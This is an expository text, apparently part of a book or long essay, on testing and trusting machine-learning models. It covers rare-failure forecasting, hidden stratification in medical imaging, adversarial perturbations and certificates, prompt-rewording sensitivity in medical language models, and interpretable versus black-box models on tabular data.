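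Counting near misses gets more information from a test. A language model can answer the same prompt safely once and harmfully the next time, so each prompt has its own probability of failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured these probabilities, took the ten highest in a test set and extended their trend to predict the highest in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

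A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is useful when the alternative is to know nothing, but the method assumes that the dangerous prompts resemble the ones in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used it on real prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Schwarzer and Niekum also show that the method can be badly wrong when people send a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. If one prompt in 100 million is dangerous, a million test prompts will probably include none, while ten billion uses will include about a hundred.

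### Errors concentrated in one group

Severe errors may fall mostly on one kind of patient, and average accuracy can hide this even when the test set includes many such patients. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a neural network that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, and 80% of the test X-rays with this diagnosis showed a drain.

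Such a network is usually scored by the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The network scored 0.87 overall. It scored 0.94 on collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 on those without, which suggests that it was partly detecting drains. It did worse on the more dangerous cases, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while patients with a drain are already being treated and are usually out of danger.

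Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification. One label covers several kinds of case, nobody has recorded which is which, and the model does much worse on some of them. They found it again in a network that detected 98.1% of hip fractures but only 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone. By those figures, these made up 13% of the fractures but about seven of the twelve that the network missed. The counts were small, but the difference in detection rates was statistically significant.

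Separate counts for each group answer Crawford's objection, but they would not have exposed the drain problem, because nobody had recorded who had a drain. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a more recent study of medical images, notes that the failures that matter to doctors don't always match the categories developers already have.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues discovered the drain problem when a radiologist looked through the cases the network had missed and noticed how many had no drain. They also tried an automatic method, which grouped the X-rays by the numbers the network computes just before its final output. In the group with many errors, 17% of the collapsed lungs had drains, compared with 84% in the group with few errors. The method worked much less well on X-rays of bones. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that,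 in general, networks learn during training to ignore variation irrelevant to the diagnosis, so their internal numbers may no longer reflect a difference between images that is causing errors.

### When use differs from the test

A model's weakness on a small group of cases becomes more serious when the model is used somewhere that group is larger. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 9,800 common cases and 200 unusual ones. The model gets 49 of the common cases wrong (0.5%) and 51 of the unusual ones (25.5%), so the hospital correctly reports 99% accuracy. A second hospital adopts the same model and has 7,000 common cases and 3,000 unusual ones. At the same error rates, the model makes 35 + 765 = 800 errors there, and its accuracy is 92%.

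Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to test a model and the data it receives in use. It can come from new patients, new equipment or the passage of time. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, write that training data almost never come from exactly the distribution of interest, though models typically work if the two are close enough. People can also cause a shift on purpose, for example with adversarial perturbations, small changes to an input chosen to make the model err.

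The rule of three is also unreliable under distribution shift. Ten thousand tests without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate only for cases like those tested. If the first hospital's tests included no cases like the second hospital's unusual ones, the bound doesn't apply to those cases, however many tests the first hospital ran.

### Is explanation the remedy?

LeCun and others who would rely on testing can accept nearly all of this. It shows that accuracy is the wrong measure, but not that anyone needs to know how the model works. Model B ranks ahead of model A on expected loss if the test is large enough, and measuring net benefit reveals the flaw in the model that calls everyone healthy. A radiologist found the problem with the missing drains by sorting through errors, and the second hospital could have found its problem by testing the model on its own patients. An interpretable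 model could also have had all of these faults.

Checking each output may also be more useful than explaining it. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) considers language models that invent legal citations. Even a model that does this in only 0.1% of requests will produce legal errors unless someone checks the citations. A clerk can catch an invented case by looking it up, without knowing why the model invented it.

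The reply is weakest on failures too rare for any practical test, since they won't show up whichever measure is chosen. Butler and Finelli considered whether knowing how a system works could replace testing for such failures. They looked at aircraft software, a useful case because engineers write it themselves and can read every line. One proposal was to have three teams write the same program separately and let the computer take a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion.

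But engineers would have to show that the failures are independent, and this requires as much testing as before. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Engineers could read the software, but this did not let them quantify its reliability.

Reading a model can still establish some things that testing can't. The first rule in the bank's list predicts default for anyone with more than two late payments. A loan officer who reads it knows that the list will make this prediction for every such applicant, including kinds of applicant that no test has included. No number of tests on a black box would prove this, and neither would a post hoc explanation of a single decision, which covers only that decision and perhaps a few similar ones. Someone would also have to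 find the dangerous case before it could be explained.

This advantage applies only to errors that people can describe in advance in terms of the model's inputs. People can often do this when the inputs are late payments and debt ratios. The inputs to a car's vision system are pixels, and nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a child about to run into the road.

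## How can a small change in the input cause a large error?

A model receives a photograph as a list of numbers that record how bright each pixel is. Changing every number slightly can completely change the model's answer while the picture still looks the same to a person. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that recognises a panda in one picture but not in a copy that looks identical. Tests on ordinary pictures rarely reveal this weakness, because only particular patterns of change trigger the error.

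### How tiny changes add up

The arithmetic is simplest for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose such a model reads d pixel values from a scan and predicts disease if the total score is above zero. Someone now shifts every pixel value by a small amount e, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every shift raises the score, so the total change is

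e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

where w₁ to w_d are the weights and the bars remove any minus signs.

If there are 10,000 pixels, every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and e is 0.01, the score rises by 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 1. A healthy scan with a score of −0.6 would then score 0.4 and count as diseased, although each pixel changed by only a hundredth of the range from black to white.

Random changes of the same size do almost nothing. If a coin toss decides the direction of each shift, most of the shifts cancel out, and the typical change in the score is

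e × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²) = 0.01 × √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 0.01

This is a hundredth of the worst case. Fewer than one in a billion billion random shifts would move the score by 0.1 or more. A tester could add random noise to a million scans, see hardly any answers change, and conclude the model is stable. The rule of three would support that conclusion for random noise, but it gives no bound for changes someone has chosen.

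### How researchers discovered the problem

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known early report of this problem. The researchers altered images of handwritten digits by an average of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and two small networks then misclassified every image. Random noise of 0.1 caused no errors in either network, and noise of 0.3 caused errors in only 4% to 5% of cases. Images altered to cause errors in one network often caused errors in others too, in one pairing 20% of the time, so keeping a model secret is only a partial defence.

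Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed these errors to the simple addition described above. Many researchers had suspected the extreme complexity of deep networks instead. They trained a logistic regression, a linear model that turns its score into a probability, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the ordinary images and 99% of the altered ones. Each pixel could change by a quarter of the range from white to black, which is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

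In a defence called adversarial training, developers add altered images with the correct labels to the training data. In one test, this cut one type of network's error rate on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise instead left the error rate between 86% and 90%.

The linear account, in which many small effects add up to a large error, is exact only for linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the account's main assumption, that a network behaves like a linear model in the region around an input. It found that an image and its altered copy lay in different linear regions, and that the network's response was less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The linear account is therefore a good explanation of why such errors are possible, but not a complete theory of deep networks.

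*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson and Kohane, 2018) reports successful attacks on image classifiers in three clinical fields, whether or not the attacker had access to the model's internal workings. Finlayson and other colleagues returned to the subject in *Science* in 2019.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

Robust accuracy is the share of test cases that a model still gets right when an attacker may change each input within a fixed limit. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models trained to resist such changes with the best ordinary models on the same sets of photographs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. The attacker could change each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, by up to 8 on the CIFAR sets and 4 on ImageNet.

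| Image set | Accuracy of the best ordinary model | Accuracy of the most robust model | Robust accuracy of the most robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

On unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, the most robust model makes about thirteen times as many errors as the best ordinary one. Part of the gap comes from the models' different designs. When Bunzel compared robust ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same design, the average loss in accuracy was 8.5 percentage points. The newest robust model in the comparison dates from 2024, so later ones may do better. But the robust accuracies come from tests against a standard set of four attacks, and a more effective attack could lower them.

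Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose the best ordinary ImageNet model gets every attacked picture wrong, much as the networks of Szegedy and colleagues did. It would make fewer errors overall than the most robust model unless attackers altered more than about 16% of the pictures. But if an error on an attacked picture did ten times as much harm as any other error, the robust model would have the lower expected loss once attackers altered about 2%. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) presents a training method with a setting that balances accuracy for regular users against robustness to attackers.

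### Do interpretable models escape?

A linear model with few inputs is largely safe from tiny input changes, because there are few of them to add up. Suppose a model has five equal weights whose squares add up to 1, as in the 10,000-pixel model. Each weight is about 0.45, so shifting all five inputs by 0.01 in the worst direction moves the score by only 0.01 × 5 × 0.45, or about 0.022, compared with 1 for the larger model.

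The small number of inputs protects the score against small changes, but not against a large change in one input. An applicant who overstates her income by half the scale would move the score by about 0.22. Some models with simple formulas also lack this protection. The logistic regression that failed on 99% of the altered digits has one weight per pixel, and anyone can display those weights as a picture.

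Decision trees and rule lists have a different weakness, because their output jumps when an input crosses a threshold, however small the change. The bank's rule list accepts the applicant with young accounts at a debt ratio of 40% but refuses her at 40.01%. A linear score, by contrast, changes in proportion to the change in an input.

*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates how small input changes can cause large errors, using ten points that a decision tree must sort into two classes. The most accurate single split classifies eight of them correctly. But all ten lie close to its threshold, so an attacker who can move each point slightly can cause all ten to be misclassified. A different split classifies only seven correctly, but it still gets seven right after any such small moves. Ordinary training chooses the first split because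 it selects only for accuracy on the original points.

Chen and colleagues then trained single trees on real data, with every input scaled to run from 0 to 1. The ordinary tree for predicting diabetes needed at most five questions to classify a patient, so a person could easily follow it. It was 74.7% accurate, and changing the inputs by an average of 0.06 was enough to reverse a correct prediction. A tree trained for robustness needed a change of 0.203 but was only 68.8% accurate, which meant nine fewer correct predictions among 154 patients. On breast cancer data and radar signals, the robust trees also needed larger input changes to reverse a correct prediction, and they were more accurate than the ordinary trees, slightly in one case and clearly in the other, although those test sets were small too. Chen and colleagues suggest that avoiding thresholds with many data points nearby also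 protects a tree from random noise in its training data.

A model can therefore be interpretable or robust without being both. But a small model makes its weak points easier to find. A bank can add up the weights of a linear model to see how far a given change could move the score, and a loan officer can see which applicants are close to a threshold. The bank could then have a person review every applicant within a point or two of it. For trees, Chen and colleagues used an exact method to find the smallest change that reverses a prediction. It worked on single trees but ran out of time on two large models, one of 100 trees and one of 300.

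If the thresholds are readable, applicants can also see what to change. This is desirable if an applicant pays off some of her debt, which makes her a safer borrower, but not if she misreports a figure that the bank doesn't check.

### What a robustness certificate promises

Developers can sometimes prove that no change below a certain size will alter a model's answer. Such a proof, called a robustness certificate, applies to one input at a time. It covers every change within the limit, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, which no test can do.

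One kind of certificate relies on a number K, the most that the model's score can change per unit of change in the input. If a model decides by whether its score is above or below zero, then

certified radius = |score| / K

No change smaller than this radius can bring the score to zero. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the inputs. In both linear examples K is 1, so an input with a score of 0.3 has a certified radius of 0.3. Shifting 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each gives a change of size 1, which is outside the radius, while shifting five inputs by 0.01 each gives a change of only 0.022.

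Engineers can get an upper limit on K for a deep network by multiplying the limits for all its layers. The product may be so large that the certified radius is too small to be useful. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid this in *LipNeXt* by building a network in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. They measure certified accuracy, the share of test cases for which the answer is correct and proven not to change within the radius.

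| Image set | Certified radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

These were among the best results for certificates of this kind, but on ImageNet they are well below the 91% accuracy of the best ordinary model. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of 81.7% is higher than the robust accuracy of 75.3% in Bunzel's comparison, but it covers much smaller changes. A CIFAR-10 picture contains 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 8 steps out of 255 gives a total length of about 1.7, twelve times the certified radius. An attacker who stays within that radius could change one value by 36 steps, or all of them by less than one step.

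Another method, randomized smoothing, runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. It works with almost any model, but it needs many runs per input and its guarantee holds only with high probability. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applied it to a model that detects attacks on computer networks. Simulated attackers succeeded on at most 8.6% of the cases that the model had classified correctly, yet certified accuracy was only between 59% and 82%. The two figures measure slightly different things, because certified accuracy also counts as failures the cases that the model got wrong or declined to answer. Even so, certified accuracy is a cautious lower limit, while the success rate of a few fixed attacks underestimates the danger.

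Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that people may think certificates guarantee more than they do. A certificate guarantees that a model's answer will stay the same when the input changes slightly, but that answer may be wrong. A model that always gave the same diagnosis would get a certificate for every patient. An input that an attacker has already altered can also be certified, and the certificate then guarantees that the wrong answer will stay the same. Most certificates also cover only one way of measuring change. Rotating a picture slightly can change thousands of pixel values by large amounts, so a certificate that covers only small total pixel changes is unlikely to apply. Cullen and colleagues fear that an organisation with a certificate will neglect its other security measures.

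Certificates are still encouraging for people who would rely on an accurate black box, because a certificate proves that a network's answer for one scan will stay the same under a certain amount of change, even if nobody understands how the network recognises a tumour. But someone has to specify in advance which changes should not affect the answer, and this is hard to do for language.

### Harmless rewording

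Two patients with the same illness may describe it in different words. A doctor would normally give them the same advice, but a language model might not. *PSF-Med* (2026) tests rewordings of questions about medical images, such as changing "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?" The rate at which answers changed often depended more on the type of rewording than on the choice of model.

Average accuracy can stay the same despite these changes. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, one per patient. After the questions are reworded, 40 correct answers become wrong and 40 wrong answers become correct. The model's accuracy is still 90%, but 40 patients now get a wrong answer because the wording changed.

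*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found this pattern in four systems that answer questions about tissue samples. Rewording the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy but changed 8% to 23% of the answers. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), rewording changed 5% to 22% of answers about how suspicious a mammogram was and 3% to 38% of answers about breast density. Most of these changes were from one wrong answer to another, so the percentages overstate the added harm. The changes still indicate that the answers depended on the wording as well as the image.

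In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how language models and doctors responded to descriptions of patients. They rewrote some descriptions in a more anxious or more colourful tone, or changed the patient's gender where it was medically irrelevant. Models and doctors decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed to see someone in person, or needed a test or referral. On the original descriptions, GPT-4o was 91.7% accurate and the doctors 90.5%, measured against the majority view of three doctors. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points on the colourful descriptions.

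A rewrite can accidentally change the medical facts, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases in which the doctors' majority recommendation stayed the same. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points on average across all the kinds of rewriting, and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 13, while the doctors' rose by 0.8. MedGemma, a medical model, had the lowest accuracy on the original descriptions but lost only 1.3 points, so ranking the models by accuracy would not have identified the most stable one.

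Those models are now old. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested four newer ones, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, by adding pressures such as emotional content to medical cases. All four reversed about 5% of their answers when judging which case was more urgent. When they had to notice a contradiction in a case, GPT-5 reversed 27% of its correct judgements and the others 6% to 15%. GPT-5's figure represents only nine cases, and models have improved since, but the results suggest that a model that is stable on one task can be unstable on another.

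A model's answers can be stable and still wrong, whether the stability is certified or only observed in tests. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested small models on 200 medical exam questions, each phrased in five styles. Gemma 2 was the most consistent model but also the least accurate, and on 77 of the questions it chose the same wrong answer all five times. A doctor who rephrased one of those questions to check the answer would have become more confident in a wrong answer.

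### Attackers and accidents

An attacker needs a reason to cause an error and some control over the input. People who send spam, write malicious software or commit fraud have both, and they can keep trying until something works. Even if only one altered input in a billion would fool the model, they may search for it, so its rarity gives little protection.

The motive for attacking a hospital's model is usually money. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks on eye-care models, summarises Finlayson and colleagues' argument about American healthcare. Official guidelines may require coverage of a procedure if the patient meets certain criteria, so someone could profit by altering a scan until a model classifies the patient as eligible. Such fraud would be hard to prove in borderline cases, where experts disagree about the diagnosis. Medical scans are also highly standardised,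 so an alteration does not have to work under different lighting or from different angles, as it would on a road sign. This argument concerns incentives and does not show that such fraud is common. In 2021, *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* noted that attacks had so far interested mainly computer scientists, but predicted that real attackers would appear as hospitals adopted more models.

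The risk is therefore greater when a model decides whether an insurer will pay than when a doctor uses it to examine her own patient. The doctor has no reason to manipulate the image, and she will almost never produce the worst pattern of 10,000 pixel changes by chance. But accidental changes to different pixels are seldom independent. A new scanner, for example, may brighten every pixel by 0.01. If half the weights in the linear model are positive and half are negative, the effects cancel out, but if all of them are positive, the score moves by 1, as much as in a deliberate attack.

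*Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models* argues that robustness in medicine must include more than resistance to attackers, since ordinary differences in wording, order, tone or urgency may change a recommendation. A hospital can measure much of this risk without looking inside the model, by wording each test case in several ways and counting how many answers change. A bank's fraud team cannot rely on past cases in the same way, because criminals will adapt to whatever model it introduces. It needs people who try to fool the model before criminals do, or a certificate that covers the changes criminals can make.

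## When do interpretable models match black boxes on tabular data?

Rudin argues that when the columns of a tabular dataset have a clear meaning, complex models, such as deep networks and random forests, are often not significantly more accurate than much simpler ones, such as logistic regression and rule lists. She assumes that analysts have prepared the data carefully, and she writes "often", so one dataset on which a black box is more accurate does not refute her. To judge her claim, one needs to know how often the two kinds of model match, and how much less accurate the simpler model is when they do not.

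Her best-known example is COMPAS, the secret score that US courts use to predict re-arrest, which takes in more than 130 factors. A learning algorithm called CORELS produced the following list from data on Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict arrest.
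3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the same data, the three rules for predicting arrest are as accurate as COMPAS and have similar rates of false positives and false negatives. A court is also less likely to miscalculate a score with so few inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS forms are common and have sometimes determined whether a person got bail.

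COMPAS is a weak test of whether complexity improves accuracy, though. Rudin says that experts designed it by hand, without machine learning, and that its documentation suggests people could follow the formula if the company published it. Its 130 factors and secret formula brought no gain in accuracy over three rules, but that doesn't show that three rules can match a deep network. Rudin adds, however, that standard machine-learning methods have also done about as well as interpretable ones at predicting re-arrest.

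Credit data provide a better test. FICO supplied borrower records with 23 inputs each for the competition launched at the 2017 symposium. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of model to predict who would default.

| Model | Accuracy on FICO data |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% |
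| Boosted trees | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model (interpretable) | 73.8% |
| Additive model with 11 inputs (interpretable) | 72.4% |
| Decision tree with seven end points (interpretable) | about 72% |

Most of these figures varied by about two points between test sets, so the ranking means little. But the tree, which fits on half a page, is about as accurate as the network. A collection of models with nearly equal accuracy is called a Rashomon set. Every model in the table, though, is wrong about more than a quarter of the borrowers, perhaps because the records don't contain enough information for any model to do better. A match at 72% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about tasks on which a black box reaches 99%.

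Rudin supports her objection to comparisons on fixed data with her own work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team then read the results, found false assumptions, corrected the data and improved the predictions significantly. Its most accurate models were small and had meaningful inputs. This is a participant's account of one project, but if the project is typical, benchmarks understate what interpretable models can do.

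### How an additive model makes a prediction

Rule lists are crude when risk rises gradually, as it does with debt. A generalized additive model (GAM) gives each input its own curve, which can have any shape, and adds up the heights of the curves:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Here b is the same starting value for everyone, and f₁(x₁) is the height of the first input's curve at this person's value. For a yes-or-no outcome, the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability.

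Suppose the bank's GAM starts at −1.6. For the applicant in the earlier example, the curves add 0.3 for one late payment, 0.6 for a debt ratio of 45% and 0.2 for the young accounts, and subtract 0.3 for the five accounts in good standing:

−1.6 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.8

A score of −0.8 means a 31% chance of default, so the bank, which lends only below 25%, refuses her. If the debt curve has a height of only 0.2 at a ratio of 40%, paying off enough debt to reach that ratio would lower her score to −1.2 and her risk to 23%. She could work this out from the printed curve. The same reduction in debt would lower anyone else's score by 0.4, whatever their other details.

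An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that gets its curves from boosted trees. Boosting adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. In popular boosting programs such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, a tree can combine several inputs, so the effect of one input can depend on the others. An EBM lets each tree use only one input and takes the inputs in turn. The trees for debt ratio then add up to one curve with many small steps, which the bank can plot.

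A plain GAM does badly when the effect of one input depends on another. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) illustrates this with bicycle rentals. In one of its models, 8 a.m. adds 246 rentals on a working day, when people commute, and subtracts 122 on a day off. A plain GAM has one curve for the hour, so its 8 a.m. effect must be the same every day. A simple average over five working days and two days off would be about +141, which is 105 too low for working days and 263 too high for days off. A separate term for working days could raise or lower the prediction for the whole day, but it couldn't add a peak at 8 a.m. on working days alone.

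EBMs can deal with this by including pairs of inputs, such as hour and type of day, and showing each pair's effect as a heat map. This makes them more accurate but harder to read. In the bicycle example, finding the full effect of the hour meant combining one curve with seven heat maps. When 25 people answered questions about how the hour changed the prediction, they got 34% right from the heat maps and 54% right from plots of CALM, a new kind of model with separate curves for different situations, such as working days and days off. Both scores are low for models that researchers call interpretable. The study did not balance the order in which people saw the two models, so practice may account for some of the difference between the scores.

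### How often additive models match boosted trees

*Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of GAM with five black boxes, including random forests, XGBoost and a neural network, on ten datasets with yes-or-no outcomes and ten with numerical ones. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) describes these GAMs as competitive with the black boxes in accuracy. Models can be called competitive despite a gap of several points, and twenty datasets are a small sample.

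Results on 24 other datasets suggest that the answer depends on whether the model predicts a category or a number. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* reports that XGBoost beat a plain GAM on five of the ten classification datasets, but on 12 of the 14 regression datasets. CALM matched or beat XGBoost on six of the classification datasets and only three of the regression datasets. An EBM with pairs did better than CALM on eight of the regression datasets, so some of CALM's loss of accuracy there came from its stricter limits on what a reader has to inspect. The models weren't tuned for each dataset, and tuning might have changed some of these results.

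One likely reason for the difference is that a classifier only has to put each case on the correct side of a threshold. If one model puts a borrower's risk at 55% and another puts it at 90%, both predict default, so they score the same on accuracy. When a model predicts a number, every deviation from the true value adds to its measured error. A GAM might therefore work as well as a black box for a bank that only accepts or refuses applicants, but might work less well for a bank that also sets interest rates by predicted risk.

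The result also depends on which interpretable model people try. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, 137 with numerical outcomes and 79 with yes-or-no ones. They included no black box, so their study can't show whether interpretable models match one, but it shows how much interpretable models differ from each other. For numerical outcomes, EBMs did best, followed by a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Linear models were among the worst. An analyst who compared a black box only with linear regression would find a trade-off as steep as the one in DARPA's chart, but much of it might disappear with an EBM.

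For yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs had a slight lead and a simple method called naive Bayes did badly. The other methods were too close to rank. Billa and colleagues also tried to use features of the dataset, such as its size and how much the two classes overlap, to predict which method would perform best, but they succeeded only for numerical outcomes. A hospital that wants to predict a diagnosis therefore has to try several interpretable models on its own records, because it cannot pick the best one from a published ranking.

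Smaller models may also take longer to train. The FICO tree came from GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for the best small tree instead of choosing one question at a time. In the tests by Billa and colleagues, GOSDT's trees were much smaller than ordinary ones and only slightly less accurate, but training took roughly a hundred times as long. The extra time matters little for a model that a court will use for years, but it matters more for a company that retrains its model every hour.

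### Tabular foundation models

Boosted trees were long the leading black-box models for tabular data, but tabular foundation models now often do better. Developers train such a network once, for example on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table of labelled examples, it can then predict outcomes for further rows without more training.

On one leaderboard from *TabArena* (2025), the foundation model TabPFNv2 came first on 11 datasets, more than any model rated above it, but tuned boosted trees had higher overall ratings. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) tested a newer foundation model, TabICLv2, on four collections of datasets, including a reduced version of TabArena. The table gives mean accuracies.

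| Collection | Datasets | TabICLv2 | CatBoost | EBM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 87.2% | 84.9% | 84.0% | 76.4% |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 88.0% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 80.6% |
| TALENT | 181 | 83.0% | 79.9% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 83.9% | 82.4% | 82.5% | 78.0% |

The EBM nearly matches CatBoost on two collections and trails it by 0.9 and 2.0 points on the others. This broadly supports Rudin's claim for EBMs and boosted trees. The results don't support her claim for logistic regression, which trails CatBoost by 4 to 9 points. The EBM compares less favourably with TabICLv2, trailing it by 1.4 to 5.1 points, and by about 3.5 points on average over all 386 evaluations, or about 35 more errors in every 1,000 cases. On 119 datasets with numerical outcomes, the typical error was 48% of the outcome's standard deviation with TabICLv2, 54% with CatBoost and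 60% with the EBM.

These tests used at most 1,600 rows for training. A network pretrained on many other tables probably has its greatest advantage when data are scarce, so the gap might be smaller for a bank with a million past loans. The measured gap may be realistic for a hospital with a few hundred rare-disease patients. Rudin made her claim before these models existed, and it now needs a qualification for small tables.

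### Foundation models with a readable last step

Some researchers have tried to keep the accuracy of foundation models and make the final calculation readable. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, did this by replacing the last part of TabICL, the predecessor of TabICLv2. Their version, KernelICL, uses the network to turn each row into a list of numbers, so that rows the network treats as similar lie close together. It then predicts a weighted average of past outcomes:

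prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Each y is 1 if the past borrower defaulted and 0 otherwise. The weights add up to 1. Two of the three versions give closer rows larger weights, and the third splits the weight equally among a fixed number of nearest rows. If the bank uses five neighbours and two of them defaulted, the predicted risk is 40%, and a loan officer can look up all five.

On 55 datasets, the best version of KernelICL was 82.88% accurate. A single run of TabICL reached 83.05%, and the usual version, which averages many runs, reached 83.33%. Miftachov and colleagues also gave TabICL an ordinary opaque last step and trained it in the same way as KernelICL. That model reached 82.91%, so making the last step readable lowered accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points.

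The most accurate version of KernelICL is hard to read because its weights are so spread out that a typical prediction draws on the equivalent of about 29% of the training rows. In a table of 10,000 past patients, that would be about 2,900 people, far too many for a doctor to look through. When the model was limited to five neighbours, accuracy fell to 81.28%. KernelICL also did less well in tests by Eisenberg and colleagues, where it trailed TabICLv2 by 0.5 to 4.7 points, though some of that gap may come from the difference between TabICL and TabICLv2.

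Eisenberg and colleagues' own method, TICL3, produces a formula instead of a list of similar cases. It works in five steps:

1. TabICLv2 predicts a probability for each training row, using the labels of other rows but not that row's own.
2. TICL3 fits one linear formula, shared by all cases, to these probabilities.
3. For a new case, it finds the 400 training rows that are most similar according to the foundation model's internal numbers.
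4. It fits a second linear formula to the errors that the shared formula makes on those rows, giving more weight to the most similar ones.
5. It adds the two formulas together and uses the result to score the new case.

Suppose the shared formula gives the debt ratio a weight of 0.5 and the second formula adds 0.3. The weight for this applicant is then 0.8, so a debt ratio ten percentage points above average adds 0.08 to her score for default. That score is exactly the sum of a baseline and the contributions of all her details.

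Over the 386 evaluations, TICL3 was 1.1 points less accurate than TabICLv2 on average. It beat CatBoost in 266 of them (69%) and was more accurate than the EBM on all four collections. Judged on accuracy alone, it might seem to have nearly eliminated the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

But the weights do not show how the foundation model chose the 400 similar cases. Even if a patient's sex has a weight of zero, it may have affected the prediction, because the foundation model may have used it to choose those cases. A hospital therefore couldn't use the zero to prove that sex played no part. With a GAM that has no curve for sex, the hospital could at least prove that sex was not an input, although other inputs may be correlated with sex.

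The hidden choice also accounts for much of the accuracy. On ten datasets, the shared formula alone was right in 76.1% of cases, and adding the second formula raised this to 89.9%. The applicant also cannot use her formula to work out what would happen at a debt ratio of 40%, as she could with the GAM's curve, because the network might then choose other borrowers and produce different weights. The bank would have to run the whole system again. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that even a small change in a case can alter the explanation substantially.

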